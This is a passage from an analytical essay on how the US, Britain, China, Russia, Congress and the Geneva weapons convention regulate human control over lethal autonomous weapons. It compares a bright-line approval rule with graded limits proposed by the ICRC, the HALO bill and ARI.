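The main safeguard is a review by senior officials, in addition to the ordinary process for buying weapons. Three officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the forces receive it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions, joined by the under secretary for research for the first and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. They check, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that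 aren't targets, that lawyers have reviewed the weapon, and that testers have tried it under realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts.

Several kinds of weapon are exempt. Semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets or target groups that an operator has selected, need no senior review. Neither do supervised systems that defend bases, crewed vessels or drones against equipment, or systems that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment. The exemption for defending bases and crewed vessels covers only sudden or massed attacks. Applied to new American versions of the six systems compared earlier, the rules would probably work like this:

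| System | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ship-defence gun | No | Supervised defence of a crewed ship |
| Missile locked on before launch | No | An operator selects the target |
| Radar-hunting munition | Yes | It selects targets unsupervised |
| Border sentry gun | Yes | It fires at people, not equipment |
| Vehicle-hunting swarm | Yes | It attacks a class of targets |
| Strike-planning agent | No | It is not itself a weapon |

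The result is sensible for the first five. The exemption for the ship's gun depends on supervision, a defensive purpose and the type of target, all of which limit the gun's freedom. The planning agent has a great deal of freedom, but it is not subject to the review because an officer approves its proposals and another system drops the bombs.

The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the review in cases of "urgent military need". Human Rights Watch urged the department to limit these waivers and make its reviews transparent, and pointed out that the directive doesn't apply to the CIA, which has carried out drone strikes. Congress has since tightened the reporting rules through the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, which requires the secretary to notify the defence committees of any waiver within 30 days, giving the reason, a description of the weapon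 and the waiver's duration. The committees must also receive a yearly report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons until the end of 2029, according to the Congressional Research Service. The committees may learn of a waiver after the weapon has been used, and the reporting rules give them no power to block it.

Nothing in this process requires a human in the loop. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* noted of the 2012 version that the phrase never appears in Pentagon policy. The 2023 text allows for weapons that attack without further human action and explains how to get them approved.

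Officials still describe the policy as if it required a human to approve each attack. A Defense Department official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* in June 2026 said that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". The directive's text doesn't support that claim if it means that a human approves each attack. If the official meant only that a human decides to activate the weapon, the claim is true of every autonomous weapon, including a mine.

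### The rewrite and the defence bills

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. In late July, Just Security was still debating what the update should contain. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has since issued it. The law requires the secretary to tell the defence committees about any change within 30 days, but that notice would not necessarily make the text public. For now, the 2023 version is the best guide to American policy.

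The memorandum contains a few clues about the new version. It calls for AI that is reliable and controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed", which describes a human on the loop. The memorandum makes commanders accountable for lawful use and doesn't mention approval of individual attacks. In Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Horowitz sees more continuity with the Biden administration's policy than change, but adds that everything depends on what the update contains.

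Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision as a Pentagon official, told NOTUS he wasn't very worried, because he trusts the military to insist on reliable weapons. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, was more concerned, fearing that removing humans from the decision would make it easier to kill and therefore to go to war. Horowitz's confidence is reasonable for weapons that might hit the soldiers using them, since armies have good reason to avoid those. It does less to address Gallego's concern, because even a perfectly reliable weapon could make war more tempting.

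Congress could settle some of this by law. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its draft of the fiscal 2027 defence bill on 10 June. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the draft would write the existing review into law. It would also require weapons to allow human supervision, include a way to intervene or stop them, have a fail-safe mechanism for manual control, and record the data and logic behind their choice of targets. The Pentagon would keep a register of failures and near misses, which could supply some of the missing evidence on how often these weapons make mistakes.

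These duties are closer to supervision than to approval, but looser than supervision because a weapon that *allows* someone to watch it satisfies the rule even if nobody does. Read strictly, the rule would still be difficult to meet for radar-hunting weapons that nobody can recall. The draft also requires that commanders and operators can exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes the provision by Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, as a way to keep lethal force under human authority. But an officer can be responsible for a death without having approved it or had any practical way to prevent it.

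The same draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, so its sponsors were not trying to stop autonomous weapons. It would also give more work to the Pentagon's independent testing office, whose budget the department proposed to cut by two-thirds. A cut that large could leave too few people to do the required testing.

The House committee's draft, approved on 5 June, is less detailed and leaves more to the Pentagon, but it goes further on planning software. It would have the department extend the directive to AI that helps "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions to use force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. This would bring the strike-planning agent under the policy for the first time. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute called it a big change. He noted that human planners with different expertise check one another, but it is almost impossible to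 see how an AI system reached its plan.

The two drafts would work better combined, since the Senate's has most of the safeguards for weapons and the House's has the wider scope. Neither binds the Pentagon unless both chambers agree on a common text and it becomes law. Liang thought it uncertain whether the Senate's rules would be enacted. Any rules that are enacted will matter partly because a later defence secretary can't repeal a statute the way they could rewrite a directive.

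### Anthropic and the Pentagon

While Congress debated what the military may do, Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, tried to limit the military's use of them by contract. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered a new policy requiring AI companies to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to drop two restrictions, which barred the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk and turned to other companies.

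Anthropic objected to the weapons on practical grounds. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* quotes its chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" but that frontier AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" to power them. The Pentagon held that the government decides how to use what it buys, within the law. The June memorandum adds another reason, that no supplier should be able to disable or alter a system soldiers depend on.

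The Pentagon's argument is strong against a company that could switch off its software during a battle, because that would give private managers a veto over a military operation. It is weaker against a restriction written into a contract in advance, because the buyer knows about the restriction and can find another supplier for the forbidden use, as the Pentagon did. Anthropic had good reason to know the weaknesses of its own models. But its argument is about what the models can do today, so it would no longer hold if trials showed that they had become reliable enough, and a manufacturer shouldn't be the only judge of that.

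If Anthropic was right that its models were not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, the senior Pentagon officials who review such weapons ought to reject one built on them. The contract clause would then matter mainly if officials waived the review or made the wrong decision. The clause was also a precaution against future use, since, according to the Congressional Research Service, the Pentagon was not publicly known to have put Claude, or any other frontier model, in an autonomous weapon.

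Meanwhile, AI already had plenty of freedom in planning strikes. NOTUS reports that Claude reportedly helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the Iran war. The disputed clause concerned weapons that attack without a human. Like the directive, it based its limits on the human's role in an attack, so it didn't cover software that helps people plan strikes.

OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon refers to existing policy on human control, according to the Lieber Institute. That policy doesn't require a human to approve each attack, so referring to it doesn't add that requirement.

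By June the conflict with Anthropic had become a legal battle, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, the American think tank that published Nguyen and Horowitz's article. The memorandum extended the Pentagon's position to the whole national security establishment. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, unless they grant an exception of at most a year. Nguyen, a former chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency, thinks this leaves open whether the company, the president, the courts or Congress should set the limits. He favours Congress, at least for domestic surveillance. Congress makes sense for weapons too, since legislators can hear the manufacturer's evidence and the military's needs but aren't responsible for selling the product or running a war.

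### Britain, China and Russia

Other governments also promise human involvement without promising that a human will approve each attack. The British defence ministry's 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, called for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Under the policy, this could mean supervising the system in real time or only setting its limits beforehand. In 2026, Al Carns said that a human must be in the loop but that Britain needs to be able to remove the human. His first claim went further than the written policy, while the second was compatible with it. Britain has also argued that existing law is sufficient.

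In 2018, China told the Geneva talks that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not on developing them. But its position paper that year defined these weapons so narrowly that the ban would barely restrict China. Among other criteria, a weapon would have to work without any human intervention throughout its mission, be impossible to stop once started, and be able to learn in ways that exceed human expectations. This definition excludes the Harpy, which doesn't learn, and any swarm with an off switch, however many vehicles it attacks without approval.

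Russia is the state most openly opposed to new rules, holding that existing law already governs autonomous weapons. In a 2024 working paper, which it cited again in November 2026, Russia argued that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns with states' defence interests, according to Jurist, a legal news service.

The British, Chinese and Russian positions differ less in practice than in wording. Britain could approve a mission and let the weapon choose the targets, China could do the same as long as it kept a way to stop the weapon, and Russia accepts no new restriction. None of them has committed to having a human approve every conventional attack.

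### What the Geneva conference decided

By March 2026, more than 70 states in the Geneva expert group supported a binding standard of "meaningful human control" or "context-appropriate human judgment and control". The standard would apply from a weapon's design through its use. The American delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care", according to the Lieber Institute.

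The American wording would require showing good faith and care, which depend on how conscientiously a person acts, instead of control, which depends on what the person is able to do. The supervisor who has twelve seconds for each strike could act in good faith and take all the care she can, and still be unable to tell a troop carrier from a bus. The usual American objection to fixed thresholds has little force here, because one of the other side's phrases, which begins with "context-appropriate," already allows for differences between weapons.

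The convention's members met for their review conference in Geneva in November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted to start negotiating a binding treaty. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to one. If all 98 belong to the convention, they make up about 77 per cent of its 128 members. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia raised procedural and legal objections. Because the convention works by consensus, their opposition was enough to block negotiations.

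On 21 November the conference agreed on a compromise that gave the expert group 2027 and 2028 to draft an international instrument. It put off deciding whether the instrument will be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, who presided, and the Swiss foreign ministry called this a significant step forward. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules, and Stop Killer Robots complained that the compromise would delay a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

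Thöni's description is partly fair, because the group now has an instrument to draft and not just a subject to discuss. But the instrument's legal form is still open, and that affects the drafting. A government that expects a voluntary framework can accept strong language on human control because nobody can hold it to that language, and then oppose making the same text binding. Opponents can also use the consensus rule to block agreement again in 2028. Supporters of a treaty could instead negotiate elsewhere, as governments did for the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines. They would not need American or Russian consent, but the treaty would not bind either country unless it joined.

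## One rule for all weapons, or rules graded by freedom

The Geneva expert group now has two years to draft its instrument and can choose between two basic designs. A *bright-line rule* applies the same requirement to every weapon, such as human approval of each lethal attack. A *graded rule* requires more of humans as a weapon's freedom grows. It might let a captain leave a ship's gun in automatic mode for ten minutes, but forbid anyone to send a drone on a week-long search of a city.

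In June 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and two other American advocacy groups asked the armed services committees in Congress for a bright-line rule: "a human operator must make the decision to approve and engage a target". The operator would need enough time and information for genuine judgment. The groups wanted the rule in a statute because the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive at any time without a vote.

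### The case for a bright line and the case against

A single rule that a person must approve every strike is easy to teach. A frightened nineteen-year-old soldier can remember "no approval, no shot", but may not remember which combination of area, duration and target allows a drone to fire by itself. Investigators can also start with a simple question, which is whether anyone approved the strike.

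A single rule for all weapons also contains no number that officials can adjust a little each year. Anyone who wants to allow attacks without human approval has to break the rule or openly ask for an exception. The history of landmines gives this argument some support. The ICRC recounts that states tightened their limits on mines in 1996, and that an overwhelming majority banned anti-personnel mines outright only a year later.

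The main objection to a bright line is that it would also apply to the automatic air defences of dozens of countries. Few of these countries would give up automatic mode, and the rest would either ignore the rule or insist on an exception for urgent defence. An exception would make the rule partly graded, because whether a defence is urgent depends on the target, the place and the time available. ARI's position shows how hard such exceptions are to avoid. Its letter says no system should decide on its own to engage a target, but its policy paper on the same subject exempts urgent defences and lets commanders waive the requirement.

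A bright-line rule also encourages token approval, since the easiest way to comply is to approve quickly. The supervisor with twelve seconds for each strike obeys the rule, and would still obey it with only two. The rule is therefore easier to weaken than it looks. An army can shorten the time for each approval, or let officers approve targets in larger groups, without changing the rule, and its records will still show that a human approved every target.

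A bright-line rule also gives armies no reason to build safer weapons. If every attack needs human approval anyway, an army gains nothing under the rule by halving a drone's search area or narrowing its target profile.

### The case for grading and the case against

The draft that the Geneva group discussed in September mostly grades its rules by the weapon's freedom. According to Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the draft's paragraph on human judgment and control calls for limits on scale, type of target, time, space and number of engagements. Under the draft, a responsible chain of command must oversee the weapon, only a human may change its targets or mission, and somebody must be able to deactivate it.

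Such a rule concentrates human attention where mistakes are most likely and most harmful. It doesn't burden the captain, but it requires a great deal of anyone who wants to send a swarm into farmland. It also gives armies a reason to limit a weapon's freedom, because they then have fewer conditions to meet.

But a limit without a number can be interpreted loosely. "Limited duration" might mean ten minutes to a lawyer in Geneva and two days to a brigade that is losing. Even one adjective can matter. In March 2026, Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026) asked states to delete "significant" from another part of the draft because it would allow unnecessarily permissive readings.

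Graded rules are also hard to verify, since an outsider can't see what search area a commander typed into a drone. But this is a weak argument for the bright line, because human approval is just as hard to verify. A graded rule is easier to check than human approval if it relies on physical limits such as fuel and warheads.

### The Red Cross proposal

In *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), the ICRC calls for a treaty with two bans that outlaw only the worst autonomous weapons and a set of limits on the others.

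One ban would cover unpredictable weapons, meaning those whose functioning and effects a user can't understand, predict and explain. Its scope is unclear. The ICRC's 2025 paper lists weapons that incorporate machine learning, and some swarms, as likely examples. If all machine learning counts, the ban would prohibit almost any drone that recognises vehicles from camera images. Elsewhere the paper focuses more on software that keeps changing after activation, and a ban limited to weapons with such software would cover far fewer of them.

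The other ban would cover weapons that target people. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes banning any autonomous weapon that is triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile represents a person. The first criterion closely follows the wording of the landmine ban. The ICRC's main reason is that a person's legal status can change within seconds. To a sensor, a soldier putting down a rifle to surrender may look much like one raising it to fire. The ICRC also fears that police forces and criminals would acquire such weapons. Stop Killer Robots adds that biased software would kill more people from groups that already suffer discrimination.

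Oddly, this ban would let a drone attack a tank and kill its crew of four, but not attack a soldier standing beside the tank. The ICRC would answer that a tank remains a military object from one minute to the next. That is a good reason to think the drone will not hit a civilian car by mistake, but it doesn't help a crew that has decided to surrender.

All other autonomous weapons could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships. The treaty would limit the area, the duration and the number of engagements, and would allow the weapons only in situations without civilians or civilian objects. As far as feasible, a human would have to be able to supervise the weapon and shut it off. If that isn't feasible, the weapon would have to be able to destroy or neutralise itself.

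The ICRC does not ask that a human approve each attack. It intends the limits it proposes to produce human control. In an earlier submission to the UN Secretary-General, it accepted that a treaty might not explicitly require "human control", provided that the principle guided the drafting.

### The HALO bill

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, or HALO bill, in the U.S. Senate on 8 June. It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons that use AI to generate, recommend or engage targets. It has three main requirements.

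The bill requires the Pentagon to identify a commander who is accountable for "each engagement or class of engagements", however much AI contributed. "Class of engagements" means that the commander can authorise a whole mission. The bill gives this role to the highest-ranking officer in the chain of command with authority over the weapon. For a platoon's drones, that could be a general hundreds of kilometres away, who could fairly answer for the limits on the mission but would rarely know enough to answer for a single strike.

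Each weapon must have limits on its actions, targets, area, time and context, and it may not widen them without explicit human authorisation. If it can't finish an attack within those limits, it must stop until humans have looked at the problem. These rules address software that gets around its own restrictions by replanning.

If an uncrewed weapon's communications fail or degrade, it must not select and engage targets that an authorised operator has not already selected.

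The wording of this safeguard is ambiguous. It refers to individual targets and specific groups, but also to "general classes or specific types of targets" that no operator has selected. On a strict reading, a jammed drone may attack only the particular tanks an operator chose. On a lenient reading, an operator who selected the class "tanks" before launch has selected all of them. The lenient reading would leave very little of the safeguard, so the drafters probably intended the strict one, but they should say so.

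The bill exempts mines. It also exempts defences against incoming munitions if there is too little time to authorise each shot and nobody is likely to be killed or badly hurt. That exemption also lists "unmanned aircraft systems", which presumably means defences against drones, but as written it exempts the drones themselves.

The bill requires records of how the weapon chose its targets and what its operators did, which would help investigators. But it only allows, and does not require, tests to examine whether operators have enough time to exercise judgment and can reject a recommendation. Given the evidence on token approval, these checks should be compulsory.

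### The five-second window

In its policy paper, ARI proposes that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the requirement when a mission demanded it, but would have to notify Congress, as the government already does for covert action and some cyber operations. Urgent defensive uses would be exempt. ARI wants human decisions to be the norm, so that anyone who removes the human has to justify it.

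ARI bases the number on research into how quickly people understand a situation. With less than about three seconds, people can't form even a minimal picture. More time improves their understanding, but the gains shrink after about seven seconds. ARI cites two studies, one that tested drivers of automated cars in a laboratory and one about telling friend from foe in combat. Drivers have to notice where the other cars are, which is much simpler than judging whether a truck is carrying soldiers or refugees.

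Five seconds is too short even by ARI's own account. ARI argues that when a whole engagement lasts ten seconds or less, there is no meaningful difference between automatic and manual modes, because the operator can't understand a recommendation and override it in time. It says the Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado was in this position, though the British inquiry found that the crew had about a minute. In the earlier missile example, the officer took three seconds to notice the request and another ten to understand it and decide.

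ARI describes the window as necessary but not sufficient. It also wants training, better displays and a certificate for each AI system stating where it should not be used. The certificate is a useful idea. ARI reports that the Pentagon had trained Maven's image recognition on the Middle East, including Afghanistan, and that it was little use in Ukraine until analysts added local images. But a legal minimum such as the window tends to become a target. A commander whose officers spend two minutes on each strike could cut that to five seconds and still be within the law.

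It is also unclear what happens if the operator does nothing. If the weapon keeps waiting, the human is in the loop, but if it fires after five seconds without a response, the human is only on the loop and the law has just added a delay. ARI's preference for semi-autonomous weapons suggests that the weapon should wait, and the comparison below assumes this.

### Four cases

A warship on the open sea has switched its gun to automatic mode, set to fire only at missiles. Several are approaching.

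An operator marks a tank on a video screen, and the drone locks on to it. Jamming then cuts the link, but the drone continues towards the tank.

An army has ordered civilians out of 20 square kilometres of farmland. It sends in 40 drones, each with one warhead, to search for armoured vehicles for two hours and attack them without human approval.

A drone searches a city district for armed men and attacks anyone who fits that description.

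| Case | Approval of every attack | ICRC | HALO bill | ARI's five-second window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship under missile attack | Forbidden in automatic mode | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed as urgent defence |
| Jammed drone locked on a tank | Allowed | Not covered; ordinary law applies | Allowed | Allowed if the operator had five seconds |
| Swarm in an emptied zone | Forbidden | Allowed within limits if predictable | Allowed after senior review, until the link fails | Forbidden without a waiver |
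| Drone hunting people in a city | Forbidden | Forbidden | Not expressly forbidden | Forbidden without a waiver |

All three proposals allow the ship to defend itself, and only the bright line prevents it. Even a five-second delay would be harmful, because the crew in the earlier example had to fire at the fast missile within about four seconds to keep the chance of a second shot. ARI's exemption is therefore essential.

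The proposals differ on land-based defences. Read literally, the ICRC's limit to situations without civilians would stop a city from using automatic defences against rockets, even though they protect the civilians below. The ICRC speaks of a combination of limits, so a treaty could perhaps relax this one for defences. The HALO bill handles these cases better. If a defensive system's engagement zone includes a densely populated area, senior officials must first certify that the system can tell military targets from civilian ones.

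Everyone allows the strike on the marked tank. The ICRC doesn't even count the drone as autonomous, because a human chose its target. (The HALO bill may cause some unnecessary work here. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select *or* engage targets by itself, where the Pentagon's definition says "and". An AI-guided drone that only steers into a marked tank might therefore need a senior review.)

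The proposals disagree if the case changes slightly. Suppose the tank drives behind a barn, the drone loses it, and a tank comes out on the other side. If the drone attacks whatever tank it sees, it has selected a target. The bright line forbids this, and so does the HALO bill on the strict reading. ARI would require another five seconds, which the operator can't use because the link is jammed. The ICRC might permit the attack, since a tank is military by nature, but only if the drone had also met the limits for autonomous weapons before launch.

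The disagreement is widest over the swarm. While the link works, approving strikes takes little of an operator's time. An operator who spent two minutes on each of the 40 strikes would be busy for 80 minutes, so two operators could manage the two-hour mission fairly comfortably if the requests didn't all arrive together. At five seconds each, all 40 decisions would take 200 seconds. The main argument for letting the swarm attack without approval is therefore that jamming could cut the link.

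Under jamming, the bright line would ground the swarm, as would a strict reading of the HALO bill. ARI would leave the choice to a commander with a waiver. The ICRC's approach could let the drones continue within their limits if they could destroy or neutralise themselves. That seems defensible only if the zone is empty, and evacuation orders seldom remove everyone. If 5,000 people lived there and 2 per cent stayed behind, 100 civilians would remain, many of them probably old or ill. A target profile of armoured vehicles would usually keep the drones from attacking these civilians directly, but the drones could still hit a vehicle parked against an occupied house.

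For the drone in the city, the ICRC's proposal and the bright line have the same effect in practice. Both forbid the drone to choose people by itself, and neither would stop an operator from choosing a particular enemy fighter and approving the attack. The ICRC's proposal therefore combines a bright line for attacks on people with graded rules for attacks on objects.

The HALO bill is weak in this case. If senior officials had approved the weapon, a commander had authorised the class of engagements and the link was working, no clause would clearly forbid the mission, though the law of armed conflict would still apply. The bill does prohibit uses of AI that pose "an unacceptable level of risk to the safety of an individual", but it doesn't define that level. The clause could prohibit almost any weapon that uses AI if enemy soldiers count as individuals. Otherwise, somebody still has to decide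 how much risk to civilians is acceptable.

ARI's rule would allow the hunt if an operator had five seconds to approve the attack on each person. That is better than having no operator, but five seconds is hardly enough time to tell whether a man holding a long, dark object is a fighter or a civilian.

A drone that carries a photograph of one militant is harder to classify. A human has chosen the target, so the bright line might be satisfied. But the human did not choose the moment of the attack, and by evening the militant could be wounded, or collecting his daughter from school. The ICRC's wording would probably forbid this drone, because its target profile represents a person. That seems the better result, since the facts that make an attack on him lawful can change between the officer's approval and the strike.

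### Who sets the limits, and who may waive them

The ICRC's proposal contains no figures for area, duration or number of attacks, so states would have to negotiate them or leave them to commanders. Treaties can set numerical limits. Besides the 1996 limits on mines, the ICRC points to the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions, which bans weapons that scatter small bombs. It exempts some weapons with fewer than ten, if each bomb is designed to find and attack a single object and can destroy and deactivate itself electronically. But this limit applies to each weapon, so an army could still release 900 small bombs in one operation by firing 100 shells with nine in each.

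The HALO bill's largest gap is that it sets no maximum area or time. The weapon must obey its limits, but the commander chooses them. A commander who chose 5,000 square kilometres and a month could comply as fully as one who chose four square kilometres and fifteen minutes. Congress would set ARI's figure, making it harder for the military to change, but that figure covers only the time for a decision.

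Waivers matter as much as limits. The ICRC's bans have none, since its proposed text on targeting people applies "in all circumstances". ARI would let operational commanders grant waivers. They know the situation best but are also under the most pressure to remove the delay. A notice to Congress records a waiver but doesn't stop it, and if commanders sent 300 notices a month, waivers would be routine. Waivers would be safer if each expired after a few days and only an officer outside the operation could renew it.

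Unlike the directive, the HALO bill has no waiver for urgent military need, but it is inconsistent about weapons already in service. It requires the defence secretary to immediately stop using any that can't be shown to comply, but also to send Congress any justification for continuing to use them. A secretary who wanted to keep a weapon would rely on the second requirement.

An army could also create its own exemption by buying faster weapons and then arguing that there is no time for approval. The ICRC rejects this argument, holding that using an autonomous weapon doesn't excuse an army from precautions that would have been feasible with another weapon. An exemption for urgent defence should therefore depend on the speed of the incoming threat, as the HALO bill's does, not on the speed of the army's own weapon.

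### How small extensions add up

Suppose an army sends out a swarm under strict limits and nothing goes wrong. The following year it uses 25 per cent more drones, lets each fly 25 per cent longer, and broadens the target profile so that 25 per cent more civilian vehicles match it. Together, these small changes nearly double the number of wrong targets the drones can be expected to come across (1.25 × 1.25 × 1.25 is about 1.95). After three such revisions, the number is about seven and a half times the original. If nothing else changed, expected harm would grow at the same rate until the supply of warheads limited it.

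Something like this may already have happened in air defence. ARI cites a 2021 study by Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts, who concluded that decades of automated air defences had gradually made a smaller human role seem normal, until the operators' main task was to approve what the machine proposed. The ICRC sees a similar danger in attack weapons, which armed forces are now developing for more kinds of target and more situations.

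Proposed limits can also be dropped before they become law. The Geneva group's draft of December 2025 included the restriction to objects that are military by nature, but the group had removed it by the draft of July 2026. The ICRC asked states to restore it and to add a ban on targeting people. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that in November Russia refused to accept even the word "negotiate" in the conference's final report.

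A partial remedy is to compare every change with the mission officials originally approved, not with last year's version. If a new review were required whenever the expected number of wrong targets rose by half, the swarm would need one at its first revision. An army that made the changes one at a time would need one at the second change, because two 25 per cent increases make a total increase of 56 per cent. The HALO bill uses roughly this baseline and requires a new review when a weapon's software, targets or surroundings differ materially from those of the approved system. But it doesn't define "materially", and it applies to new variants of a weapon, so a commander who sends the same drones over a larger area for a longer time may never trigger a review.
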